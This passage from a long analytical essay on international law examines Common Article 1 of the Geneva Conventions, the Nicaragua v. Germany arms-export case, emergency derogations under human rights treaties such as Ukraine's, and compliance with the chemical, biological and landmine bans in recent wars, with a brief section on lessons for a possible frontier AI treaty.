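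The Court went further in its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, concluding that every party to the Geneva Conventions must ensure that others comply, "whether or not it is a party to a specific conflict". The Court gave little reasoning for this external duty. Judge Pieter Kooijmans complained that it had not explained the basis for its conclusion and that the drafting records did not support it. Advisory opinions also do not bind states as judgments do. The Court repeated the point in July 2024 in another opinion on the Palestinian territories, saying that all parties to the Fourth Convention must ensure Israel's compliance while respecting the UN Charter.

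### Nicaragua's case against Germany

In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany over its military exports to Israel and asked the Court to halt them during the case. Nicaragua said Germany had authorised more than €326 million of exports in 2023, over ten times the figure for 2022. Germany argued that Article 1 requires a proper risk assessment before each export decision, but does not forbid all military support to a country at war. It did not deny that the article could impose duties on a state outside a conflict.

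In *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), the ICJ refused by fifteen votes to one to order a halt. It relied on Germany's account of its licensing system and of a fall in approvals from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Germany also said that 98 percent of the licences granted since 7 October 2023 were for equipment other than "war weapons". But the Court repeated the 2004 reading of Article 1 and reminded all states of their duties on arms transfers, "in order to avoid the risk" that parties to a conflict would use the arms to violate the Conventions.

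The word "risk" matters for a supplier because a duty that depends on risk begins earlier than one that depends on knowledge. If M is responsible only if it *knows* that N will fire the shells it supplies at hospitals, M has a reason not to ask how N will use them. Cleveland concludes that suppliers must actively find out. She contrasts Germany's system, as Germany described it, with the Dutch system, which a court of appeal in The Hague had criticised in February 2024. The Dutch government had weighed its relations with allies against the risk that Israel would misuse F-35 fighter parts, and it saw no duty to keep reviewing a standing licence.

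Cleveland records that both Nicaragua and Germany accepted that Article 1 includes positive duties to prevent violations by other states. Germany had strong reasons to deny this, as the defendant and a major arms exporter, so its concession is better evidence of what states accept than another expert report would be. But it is still one government's position, and Germany understands the duty much more narrowly than Nicaragua does. In its order, the Court did not decide whether Germany had complied or whether the Court itself had jurisdiction.

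Germany's conduct since then is harder to interpret. *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, reports that Germany stopped approving licences for weapons usable in Gaza on 8 August 2025 and resumed on 23 November, after a ceasefire. It cites a *Der Spiegel* report that Germany then approved licences for €800 million of military equipment in the first half of 2026. The total does not show how much of this equipment Israel could use in Gaza. The pause is consistent with the duty the ICRC describes, but it is weak evidence that Germany thought the law required it, because governments also restrict arms sales for political reasons.

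### Whether a court can decide such a case

Germany filed objections to Nicaragua's case in October 2025, which suspended the proceedings on whether Germany had broken the law. At hearings in September 2026, its lawyers said that no legal dispute had existed when Nicaragua sued and that the claims under the Geneva Conventions fell outside the Court's jurisdiction. They also argued that the judges could not assess Germany's exports without first deciding whether Israel, which was not a party to the case, had acted lawfully.

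This last objection rests on the Court's 1954 *Monetary Gold* case, under which it will not decide a dispute if it must first determine the responsibility of an absent state. Nicaragua replies that it is suing Germany over Germany's own conduct (Law for Palestine, *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ*, 2026). Goldmann's *Empty Promises* (2026) criticizes the German government and finds its objections mostly unconvincing, with the possible exception of this one. The objection could also affect other cases, because claims that a state failed to restrain its ally will usually involve an ally that has not agreed to appear. A broad version of the rule would therefore keep most claims under the external duty out of court.

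The case was still pending in late November 2026. Reuters' *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case* had reported that a ruling on jurisdiction was expected before the end of the year. Talmon (2025), in *Nicaragua v. Germany*, estimated that it would come in the first half of 2027, with a final judgment around 2030 if the case continues. M could keep sending N shells throughout a case of that length.

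A recent judgment may weaken the argument based on Israel's absence. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The Gambia could bring the case, although the killings did not affect it directly, because the Court accepts that every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing it observed.

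In 2007 the Court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide then occurs. The majority dropped that condition in the Myanmar case, according to the Croatian broadcaster N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo*. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, emphasises that a serious risk of genocide can be enough for a breach. Tom Dannenbaum, a Stanford law professor whom N1 quotes, thinks a court could now decide that a state failed to prevent genocide without deciding whether anyone committed it.

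The same reasoning could apply to Article 1. A court might consider only what M knew about the risk and what it did, without ruling on N's guilt. But the analogy is incomplete, because the Genocide Convention expressly requires states to "prevent" the crime and gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes. The Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" and have no such jurisdiction clause, so Nicaragua's claims under them depend on separate declarations in which it and Germany accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

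### Compared with the weapons bans

Article 1 strengthens every provision of each Geneva Convention, so it supports the duty to tell a prisoner's government about his capture as much as the ban on torturing him. The weapons bans are narrower because their absolute wording covers only listed acts, but stricter because it allows no exceptions for military necessity.

| Question | Common Article 1 | Chemical and landmine bans |
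|---|---|---|
| What does the absolute wording cover? | Every duty in the Conventions, along with its exceptions | The acts listed in the main promise |
| May a state help a violator? | No, by implication from "ensure respect" | No, by an express ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing |
| Must it try to stop other states' violations? | Yes, according to the ICRC and the ICJ; the United States disagrees | Not under the main promise |

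The bans on assistance in weapons treaties are clearer than Article 1 and don't depend on a disputed reading. But a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention probably does not breach its main promise if it stays silent and keeps selling wheat to a state that has used sarin, because silence is not assistance. Under the ICRC's reading of Article 1, the same silence could be a breach if the silent state had real influence over an attacker that was killing civilians in violation of the Geneva Conventions.

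The Convention on Cluster Munitions comes closer to a positive duty. Besides banning assistance, it requires parties, under Article 21, to make their "best efforts" to discourage states outside the treaty from using the weapons. Article 21 specifies whom a party must try to influence, which Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions does not. But it is less demanding than the ICRC's reading of Article 1, and it also allows parties to fight alongside allies that have not given up cluster munitions.

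## Emergency derogation and the rights that cannot be set aside

The weapons bans make no allowance for emergencies, but two major human rights treaties let a government set aside some of its duties while the country is in danger. Lawyers call this *derogation*. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a UN treaty, allows it, as does Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950). The government must declare the derogation, and the state remains a party to the treaty throughout. The duties that a government cannot set aside even in an emergency are the treaty's *non-derogable core*.

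A night curfew in a shelled city is a typical use of derogation, which lets the government restrict freedom of movement openly and lift the curfew when the shelling stops.

### The tests for a valid derogation

The drafters of Article 15 worked from an early UN draft of Article 4, so the two clauses are very similar.

| Test | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation |
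| Measures | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same |
| Other law | Consistent with the state's other international duties; no discrimination solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion | Consistent with the state's other international duties |
| Notice | Immediate notice to the other parties through the UN, with the provisions and reasons, and again when the derogation ends | Full information to the Council of Europe on the measures and reasons, and again when they end |
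| Non-derogable core | Life; freedom from torture, slavery, prison for unpaid debts and retroactive punishment; recognition as a person before the law; thought, conscience and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment |

Later protocols to the European Convention add two bans that states cannot set aside in an emergency, one on the death penalty and one on trying someone twice for the same offence.

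The registry of the European Court of Human Rights summarises the court's case law on these tests in its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). An emergency must be actual or imminent and must threaten the organised life of the community. The ordinary restrictions that the Convention allows must be plainly inadequate to deal with it. A crisis in one region can qualify, as terrorism in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey did. The court has never had to define "war", because serious violence short of war counts as a public emergency.

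To decide whether a measure was strictly required, the court considers factors such as whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether the measure had safeguards against abuse, and whether the government kept reviewing whether it was needed. The measure must also have a real connection to the emergency. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkey detained people under a law that the state of emergency had not changed. The court held that the derogation did not cover detentions without evidence under that law, because Turkey was not applying any emergency measure.

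The test of consistency with other law prevents a government from using a derogation to escape a different treaty. If a government derogated from the European Convention, the Geneva Conventions would still forbid it to mistreat prisoners of war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid it to fire nerve gas. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page lists a 2024 case in which Turkey's measures failed this test because they violated diplomatic immunity.

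A state may also derogate when it does not need to, because many Convention rights, including privacy and free expression, already allow restrictions for national security. The court therefore first checks whether the measure fits those ordinary limits, and considers the derogation only if it does not. This is why governments usually state in their notices that their measures "may" involve a derogation.

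### Deaths from lawful acts of war

In peacetime, the European Convention allows state agents to kill only when force is absolutely necessary to defend someone, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. An army that shells an enemy barracks at night may be doing none of these things, even though the law of war permits the attack. Without an exception, a state could hardly fight a war and comply with the Convention.

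Article 15 therefore allows a state to derogate from the right to life "in respect of deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". The law of war determines which acts are lawful. Shelling the barracks can be lawful, but shooting soldiers who have surrendered cannot. The Covenant has no such exception because it forbids only "arbitrary" killing, and the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law of war determines what is arbitrary in combat.

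According to the European Court of Human Rights, no state had derogated for a military mission outside its own territory by 2023. The court has sometimes given states the flexibility they would have gained by derogating. In *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), it accepted that a state may intern prisoners of war and dangerous civilians in an international conflict without derogating, although the Convention's article on liberty does not list internment as a permitted ground for detention. The judges read that article in the light of the Geneva Conventions. The result is sensible, but it gives governments less reason to derogate, because they can get much of the same freedom without announcing anything.

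### Who reviews a derogation

The Strasbourg court gives governments a "wide margin of appreciation", meaning that it defers to their judgement within limits. It defers most on whether an emergency exists, because national authorities are closer to events. Rejections of a government's claim that an emergency exists are rare. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court, found that no emergency justified the derogation by the Greek colonels, who had seized power two years earlier. In 2021 the court found that Armenia had not shown that post-election protests in Yerevan threatened the life of the nation.

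*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) shows how the court treats the later tests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain passed a law allowing the government to detain foreigners indefinitely without charge if it suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them. Britain derogated from the right to liberty because the Convention did not otherwise permit such detention.

The court accepted that there was an emergency. It said a government does not have to wait for disaster to strike, and it noted the London bombings of July 2005, which happened years after the derogation. But it found the detention scheme disproportionate and discriminatory because it applied only to foreigners, although some British citizens posed a similar threat. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had reached the same conclusion in 2004. The Strasbourg court's approach was to disagree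 with the national judges only if they had misapplied Article 15 or been manifestly unreasonable.

The judgment was a real check on a government that claimed to be protecting lives, but it came more than seven years after the detentions began and nearly four years after Parliament replaced the scheme.

Review under the Covenant is weaker because the findings of the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, do not bind states as a court's judgment does. The Committee examines states' reports and can hear individual complaints against states that have agreed to this. It once called Britain's emergency powers in Northern Ireland "excessive" and suggested that Britain withdraw its derogation. In 2001 the Strasbourg court found nothing in those comments to show that Britain was breaking the Covenant.

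### Ukraine's notices since 2022

Ukraine had derogated from both treaties in 2015 over the fighting in Donetsk and Luhansk. It sent a much broader notice on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. The Council of Europe's *Note verbale* (2022) contains the text, which lists 23 measures available under martial law, including curfews, compulsory labour, seizure of property, bans on demonstrations, control of the media and internment of an enemy state's citizens.

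Ukraine seems to have drafted the notice in haste. It sets aside the Covenant's Article 20, which requires states to ban propaganda for war, though it is hard to see why Ukraine needed to do so. It also sets aside the European Convention's Article 16, which permits restrictions on foreigners' political activity and so imposes no obligation on the government.

Ukraine narrowed the list in April 2024. The Council of Europe's *Notification of Partial Withdrawal of Derogation* (2024) dates the change to 4 April for the European Convention. The matching United Nations notice, *Ukraine : notification en vertu du paragraphe 3 de l’article 4* (2024), cites only eight of the 23 measures. The number of Covenant articles affected fell from 14 to five.

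| Status after April 2024 | Covenant | European Convention and its protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Still set aside | Movement; privacy and the home; expression; assembly; political participation | Private life and the home; expression; assembly and association; property; education; free elections; movement |
| Restored | Equality of women and men; freedom from forced labour; liberty; safeguards for foreigners facing expulsion; ban on war propaganda; association; children's rights; equality before the law; minority rights | Freedom from forced labour; thought, conscience and religion; an effective remedy; freedom from discrimination; Article 16 on foreigners' political activity |
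| Never set aside | The whole core | The whole core, including the right to life |

Ukraine did not list the right to life in its 2022 or 2024 derogations, so it has not claimed the exception for lawful acts of war, even though it is at war. Its lawyers presumably expect the court to interpret that right in light of the law of war, as it did with the right to liberty in *Hassan*.

One treaty can limit a state's power to derogate from another. The European Convention allows a state to derogate from freedom of religion, and Ukraine did so in 2022. But the Covenant does not allow derogation from that freedom, and the European Convention requires any derogation to be consistent with the state's other international obligations. Ukraine could therefore gain little from this derogation.

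Some media misreported the 2024 change, so the Council of Europe clarified in *Ukraine* (2024) that Ukraine had reduced the derogation. The Council's *Note of Information* (2024) says that the derogation no longer covers the right to an effective remedy. But in January 2025 Ukraine gave notice that it had to *continue* derogating from that right, and from the rights to liberty, a fair trial and privacy, because of its wartime rules of criminal procedure. These rules allow a detention order to run for up to two more months if a court cannot hold a preparatory hearing.

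According to the same notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down a similar rule on detention in July 2024. The court was still limiting emergency powers in the third year of the full-scale war.

The derogation has lasted as long as martial law, which Ukraine first declared for 30 days. On 26 October 2026 parliament extended martial law for another 90 days, until 29 January 2027. UNN's *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine* (2026) reports that one member counted this as the current parliament's 21st such vote. The derogation notices have also become routine. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2026) contains the notice sent in summer 2026, which gives the dates and the decree and cites Russia's continuing aggression, but does not name the rights affected or explain why Ukraine still needs to restrict each of them.

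### Compared with absolute wording

On 15 July 2025, Ukraine's parliament voted to suspend the landmine treaty and approved an extension of martial law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* records that Ukraine reported the extension to the Council of Europe the following month. The human rights treaties gave Ukraine a recognised procedure for restricting rights in war, so any dispute would be about how far it could restrict them. The landmine treaty had no comparable procedure for suspending obligations, and the dispute was about whether Ukraine could suspend it at all.

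Because a derogating state stays in the treaty, it can also return to full compliance in stages, as Ukraine partly did in 2024. Other governments and the people affected can see what the state claims to need and dispute it, though how much they can see depends on the quality of its notice. When Moldova declared an energy emergency in March 2026, it gave the Council of Europe its reasons and a list of possible measures, but did not name the articles it was derogating from. Moldova had earlier taken more than three months to report that a previous emergency had ended in December 2023.

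The main danger is that the emergency never ends. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as "temporary", but the court's judgments have never expressly required the emergency to be temporary, and the court accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years. The court does apply the test of strict necessity more firmly as a danger declines, which helps after a failed coup but much less in a war that remains intense for years.

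Courts can also weaken a non-derogable right through interpretation. On 24 November 2026 the court ruled on Poland, Latvia and Lithuania's returns of migrants to Belarus, which had encouraged them to cross the border. It held that such a return does not by itself violate the ban on torture and ill-treatment, though it found violations for some applicants, including children. The European Law Blog's *The Grand Chamber's Instrumentalisation Judgments* calls this "a de facto derogation from a non-derogable right". That is a critic's view, but interpretation could weaken a "never under any circumstances" clause in the same way, since somebody still has to decide what the ban covers.

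Derogation suits duties that a state can resume with little lasting harm. A government can lift a curfew, or return a requisitioned lorry and compensate its owner, but it cannot undo a gas attack or recover a released pathogen. If a treaty allowed derogation from a ban on chemical or biological weapons, a single misuse of that clause could do all the damage the treaty was meant to prevent. Human rights treaties partly reflect this distinction, because their non-derogable core includes protections against killing and torture but not the rights to property and assembly. The core also includes bans on retroactive punishment, which can be corrected on appeal, and on jailing people for unpaid debts, which no emergency requires, so irreversibility is not the only reason for including a right.

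Derogations from human rights treaties and arms treaties also differ in whom they harm. When Ukraine bans demonstrations, the people harmed are mostly in Ukraine, and Norway has no reason to ban demonstrations in response. If a party to an arms treaty derogated from a limit on missiles, its neighbours would be less safe and would have a strong reason to derogate too.

### What a security treaty could borrow

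Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty could adopt several of these features without creating a court. They could separate the duties a state may suspend in an emergency from those it may not. They could require the state to proclaim the emergency publicly and to tell the other parties which provisions it is setting aside, what measures it is taking and why. They could also improve on the human rights treaties by making each derogation expire after a fixed period. The Covenant and the European Convention set no such period, and Ukraine's 90-day periods come from its own decrees.

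Notice of a derogation would be harder to obtain under a weapons treaty, however. A curfew works only if people know about it, so a government loses nothing by announcing it. A government that plans to exceed a weapons limit may want to surprise its enemy, and a truthful notice would reveal the plan. Inspectors would therefore need to be able to detect undeclared derogations.

The test of strict necessity depends much more on courts. Under the European Convention, a detained person can bring a case, and the government must defend its measures before judges. A state harmed by another's breach of an arms treaty often has no court to go to, and the evidence may be a military secret. Without an independent reviewer, the derogating government would decide for itself what was "strictly required". Drafters could limit that discretion by allowing derogation only after a specific event, such as an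 armed attack on the state's territory, and by listing the measures the state may then take. They could also require the other parties to approve a derogation before it takes effect, though governments would probably resist having to ask permission during an invasion.

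## How states bound by the bans have behaved in recent wars

The three weapons bans differ in who checks whether states obey them during a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate at the OPCW. Parties to the Ottawa Convention can question one another, but campaigners and journalists produce most of the published evidence on landmines. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Accusations about biological weapons therefore usually go unresolved, whereas those about chemical weapons can lead to laboratory results.

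### Syria's chemical attacks after 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, within weeks of the attack on Ghouta, and declared chemical weapons at 26 sites. Its forces kept using chemical weapons for at least four more years.

In Syria, an OPCW fact-finding mission established whether someone had used a chemical as a weapon, and a separate body then tried to identify who had done so. The second body was at first a joint team of the UN and the OPCW, which began with the nine cases listed in a report by the United Nations (2016). The joint team blamed government forces for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later that year. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to have the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators.

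The new team has published five reports. One attributes an attack on Marea to ISIL, and the other four together attribute six attacks to Syrian government aircraft. The table's sources are Al-Bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* for Ltamenah, Global Issues' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021) for Saraqib, OPCW (2023) for Douma and OPCW (2026) for Kafr Zeita.

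| Attack | Agent | People harmed | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | 35 named people injured, dozens more affected | January 2026 |
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 16 affected | April 2020 |
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | At least 30 affected | April 2020 |
| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | At least 60 affected | April 2020 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | At least 12 affected | April 2021 |
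| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 named people killed, dozens more affected | January 2023 |

The evidence for the Kafr Zeita attack centres on an industrial gas cylinder engraved "CL2", the formula for chlorine gas. The fact-finding mission linked the cylinder to the attack through chemical analysis, a mechanical study and computer simulations (OPCW, 2022). The attribution team then commissioned further tests, including on the corrosion inside the cylinder and the loss of zinc from its brass valve. It used the chemical data partly to assess whether someone had staged the scene. The team compared the physical evidence with satellite images, weather data and 53 witness statements, and concluded that a Syrian helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder.

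The OPCW team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe. International commissions of inquiry also use this standard, which is lower than the one in a criminal trial. The team cannot formally declare a state in breach of the Convention. Assad's government and Russia denied the findings at the time, but the team found no concrete information to support the former government's account of Kafr Zeita.

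The OPCW's members voted to penalise Syria in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes suspend Syria's rights*, they took away rights including Syria's vote, "without prejudice" to its obligations. Syria therefore kept all its duties, whereas a state that suspends a treaty is released from its duties under it. The penalty can't have stopped the attacks in the table, because the last of them had happened three years earlier.

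### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025), Fernando Arias, then director-general, described 11 years of obstruction by Assad's government. The new authorities gave the attribution team full access to the country for the first time, which helped it complete the Kafr Zeita report more than nine years after the attack.

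Inspectors also had a much larger programme to examine than Syria had declared. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets left over from Assad's rule. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that by August OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November another team found equipment probably linked to making or using chemical weapons.

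The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, and the council adopted it by consensus (Abdulghany, 2026, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*).

The hidden bombs and rockets mean that Syria was violating the ban on keeping chemical weapons even in months when it did not use any. Inspectors worked on the Syrian case throughout those years and were strongly suspicious of the declaration, but the government controlled access to the sites and could keep them from getting proof.

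### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and each accuses the other of breaking it. In May 2024 the OPCW considered the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. Ukraine then asked the organisation to examine samples from the front.

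Three OPCW visits confirmed that CS tear gas was present. OPCW (2024) covers a grenade and soil from a trench, OPCW (2025) covers samples from three incidents in October 2024, and OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) covers an incident near the village of Mariivka on 28 February 2025.

At Mariivka, a Ukrainian border guard intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone and saw on the screen power lines that he recognised as being near his dugout. The head of his group fired at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. The drone came down and caught fire, and soldiers found two gas grenades beside it. Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting samples the next day. The OPCW team checked the dates and locations recorded in the digital files, interviewed six people and sent the samples to two laboratories. Working independently, both laboratories found CS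 in the grenades and in the soil and vegetation around them.

On the three visits, the OPCW's staff had to determine whether Ukraine had really found the grenades at the front. None of the visits established who had sent the grenades. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that the staff told member states their task was "never to look at where the grenades came from".

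In November 2026, an investigation led by Ukraine with OPCW assistance concluded that Russian forces had dropped tear gas on Ukrainian troops from a drone in September 2024. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, describes this as the first time an investigation had connected the gas to the Russian military. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which the investigators say shows the drop. The OPCW's statement confirmed only that the samples contained CS tear gas. The attribution to Russia therefore comes from Ukraine, a party to the war, though the laboratory evidence is independent. A week later, 34 states and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW's mechanisms be used to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged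 use*.

Ukraine reports 14,000 Russian chemical attacks since 2022. The OPCW has tested samples from only a handful of them. Ukraine often cannot identify the chemical because it lacks the equipment. Its army recorded 323 cases in one month of 2024 and had identified the substance in only 15. The 14,000 figure is based on reports from the front, so it could include mistakes and miss real attacks.

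The most serious accusation concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. *Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirms Russia's use of chemical weapons* (Shumilin, 2025) reports that Ukraine lists it among the chemicals in Russian munitions and that the United States accused Russia of using it in May 2024. Russia told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces had fired chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия* (RIA Novosti, 2026). The three OPCW reports confirm CS but not chloropicrin, so both accusations remain claims by governments.

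The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chloropicrin in one of its schedules, so the chemical cannot count as a riot control agent. Firing it at soldiers would plainly break the promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. The separate ban on using tear gas in warfare lacks that phrase, but the OPCW regards tear gas used in warfare as a chemical weapon, so the main promise covers it too.

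Ukraine could also request assistance under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a state can do this if an enemy has used riot control agents against it as a method of warfare. Such a request leads directly to an OPCW investigation. Ukraine used the less formal technical visits instead.

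### The accusations against Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. On 24 April 2025 the United States formally determined that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024. The United States imposed sanctions that June and a second round by July 2026. American diplomats then told the OPCW's executive council that their conclusion rested on a "rigorous, independent technical analysis", according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026).

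Sudan denies the American allegations and set up a national committee to investigate them. Its spokesman said Washington had lost its credibility, according to The New York Sun's *Sudanese Forces Return to Khartoum Despite Crossing Red Line*. The United States refused to accept the committee as a substitute for international inspection.

Other investigators have found supporting evidence. Open-source researchers located photographs and videos from September 2024 that show chlorine containers and a yellow-green cloud near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum. Five chemical weapons experts said the images were consistent with containers dropped from the air. Former OPCW officials later interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi, two of whom described a military aircraft over the refinery, barrel-like objects, and about 20 workers with breathing problems. The Leader's *No Seat in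 The Hague* (2026) reports that the officials found the testimony credible and consistent, but that they did not identify the substance or conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon.

In September 2026 *The Washington Post* published documents and footage that appeared to show Sudan's army making and testing chlorine bombs. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, thought the material was consistent with a chemical weapons programme but not enough to show use. Another former official, Gareth Williams, pointed out that Sudan would break the Convention just by making such a bomb (The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026)). Manufacture may be easier to prove than use, because a workshop and its equipment last longer than chlorine gas.

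The OPCW has made no finding against Sudan. Several members have asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX of the Convention. On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said she was disappointed not to have received enough detail and asked states with evidence to submit it.

Sudan lost its seat on the executive council the same day, effective May 2027. This may be a penalty, since the United States had urged members to elect only states in full compliance. But Rwanda, which faced no comparable accusation, also lost its seat, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

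### Russia's complaint about biological laboratories

Shortly after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had supported laboratories in Ukraine since 2005, and both countries said the work protected public and animal health. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

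Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, parties promise to consult one another about problems with the treaty. Russia used this article to call a formal meeting in Geneva in August and September 2022. The parties had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft.

Russia submitted documents and questions on subjects including the pathogens in the laboratories and an American patent for a drone that could release insects. The United States and Ukraine replied, and other governments commented. The meeting worked by consensus, so Russia, the United States and Ukraine could each block any conclusion. Its final report recorded the questions and answers and the lack of consensus on the outcome.

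Article VI then allowed Russia to complain to the UN Security Council, which can order an investigation. On 2 November 2022 Russia proposed a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the three vetoes.

Under the procedure, Russia had to present its case and received answers on the record, and the vote showed how few governments it had persuaded. The procedure could not establish what the laboratories had done. A visit would have helped, but inspectors would still have had to judge whether the work had a peaceful purpose. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia's main complaint was about their development.

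No international investigation has found that a party used biological weapons in a recent war, but parties can hide violations of the Convention. The Soviet Union joined as a founding party and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

### Mines on the border between Cambodia and Thailand

Cambodia and Thailand, both parties to the Ottawa Convention, fought along their border in July and December 2025. Mines injured Thai soldiers, and Thailand accused Cambodian forces of laying them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Thailand also presented evidence that the mines were new.

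Cambodia denied the accusation. In February 2026 its mine authority said the country does not produce, stockpile or lay anti-personnel mines (CMAA, 2026). It attributes the contamination to decades of earlier fighting (AKP, *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border*, 2026).

The explanation is plausible in general, because Cambodia is still one of the most heavily mined countries, but it would not account for a mine with a clean casing under freshly dug soil. Even a freshly laid mine is not evidence of which soldier laid it, and someone could have dug up an old mine and reused it. In ICBL's *Statement on Compliance* (2025), campaigners who visited the border reported "the apparent presence of caches" of mines and asked both governments to investigate openly.

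Article 8 of the treaty provides for consultation, then requests for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and finally a fact-finding mission. By December 2025, the parties' compliance committee and the Secretary-General had both taken up the dispute. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's final report takes note of their work and of both countries' views, but assigns no blame. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch listed the border among the places where mine use had increased, but did not name Cambodia among the states it considered responsible for using mines. Thailand's accusation therefore remains unconfirmed.

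Sudan and Yemen are investigating allegations of mine use on their territory and updated the other parties at the same meeting. The final report welcomed their commitment to resolve the outstanding issues but gave no findings. Both countries also have armed groups that could have laid the mines. In 2013 the Yemeni prime minister's office acknowledged one violation, during the 2011 uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh.

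Of the five governments that Landmine Monitor's 2026 findings list as recent users of landmines, only Ukraine's is a party to the treaty. Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia never joined.

### Reasons for low use

Few violations have been confirmed, partly because they are hard to confirm. Most parties to the bans are also at peace in any given year and have no occasion to use a banned weapon. Restraint among those at war could have several explanations.

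One possible reason states refrain from using chemical weapons is that they have little military value. Anneleen van der Meer, a researcher on chemical weapons, explains in allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* (2026) that chlorine disperses quickly in heat and seldom kills, because armies can't deliver it precisely. It mainly causes panic and drives people into the open, where ordinary weapons can hit them. An army with good artillery and drones may have little need for that help. But Ukraine says Russia uses tear gas for this purpose, so low military value can't fully explain why states refrain.

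Fear of retaliation may matter too. Most of the people Syria gassed had no air force or chemical arsenal to retaliate with, and the RSF is in a similar position. This fits the theory that governments avoid using gas against enemies who could respond in kind, but it also fits the simpler explanation that desperate governments in civil wars will use whatever weapons they have.

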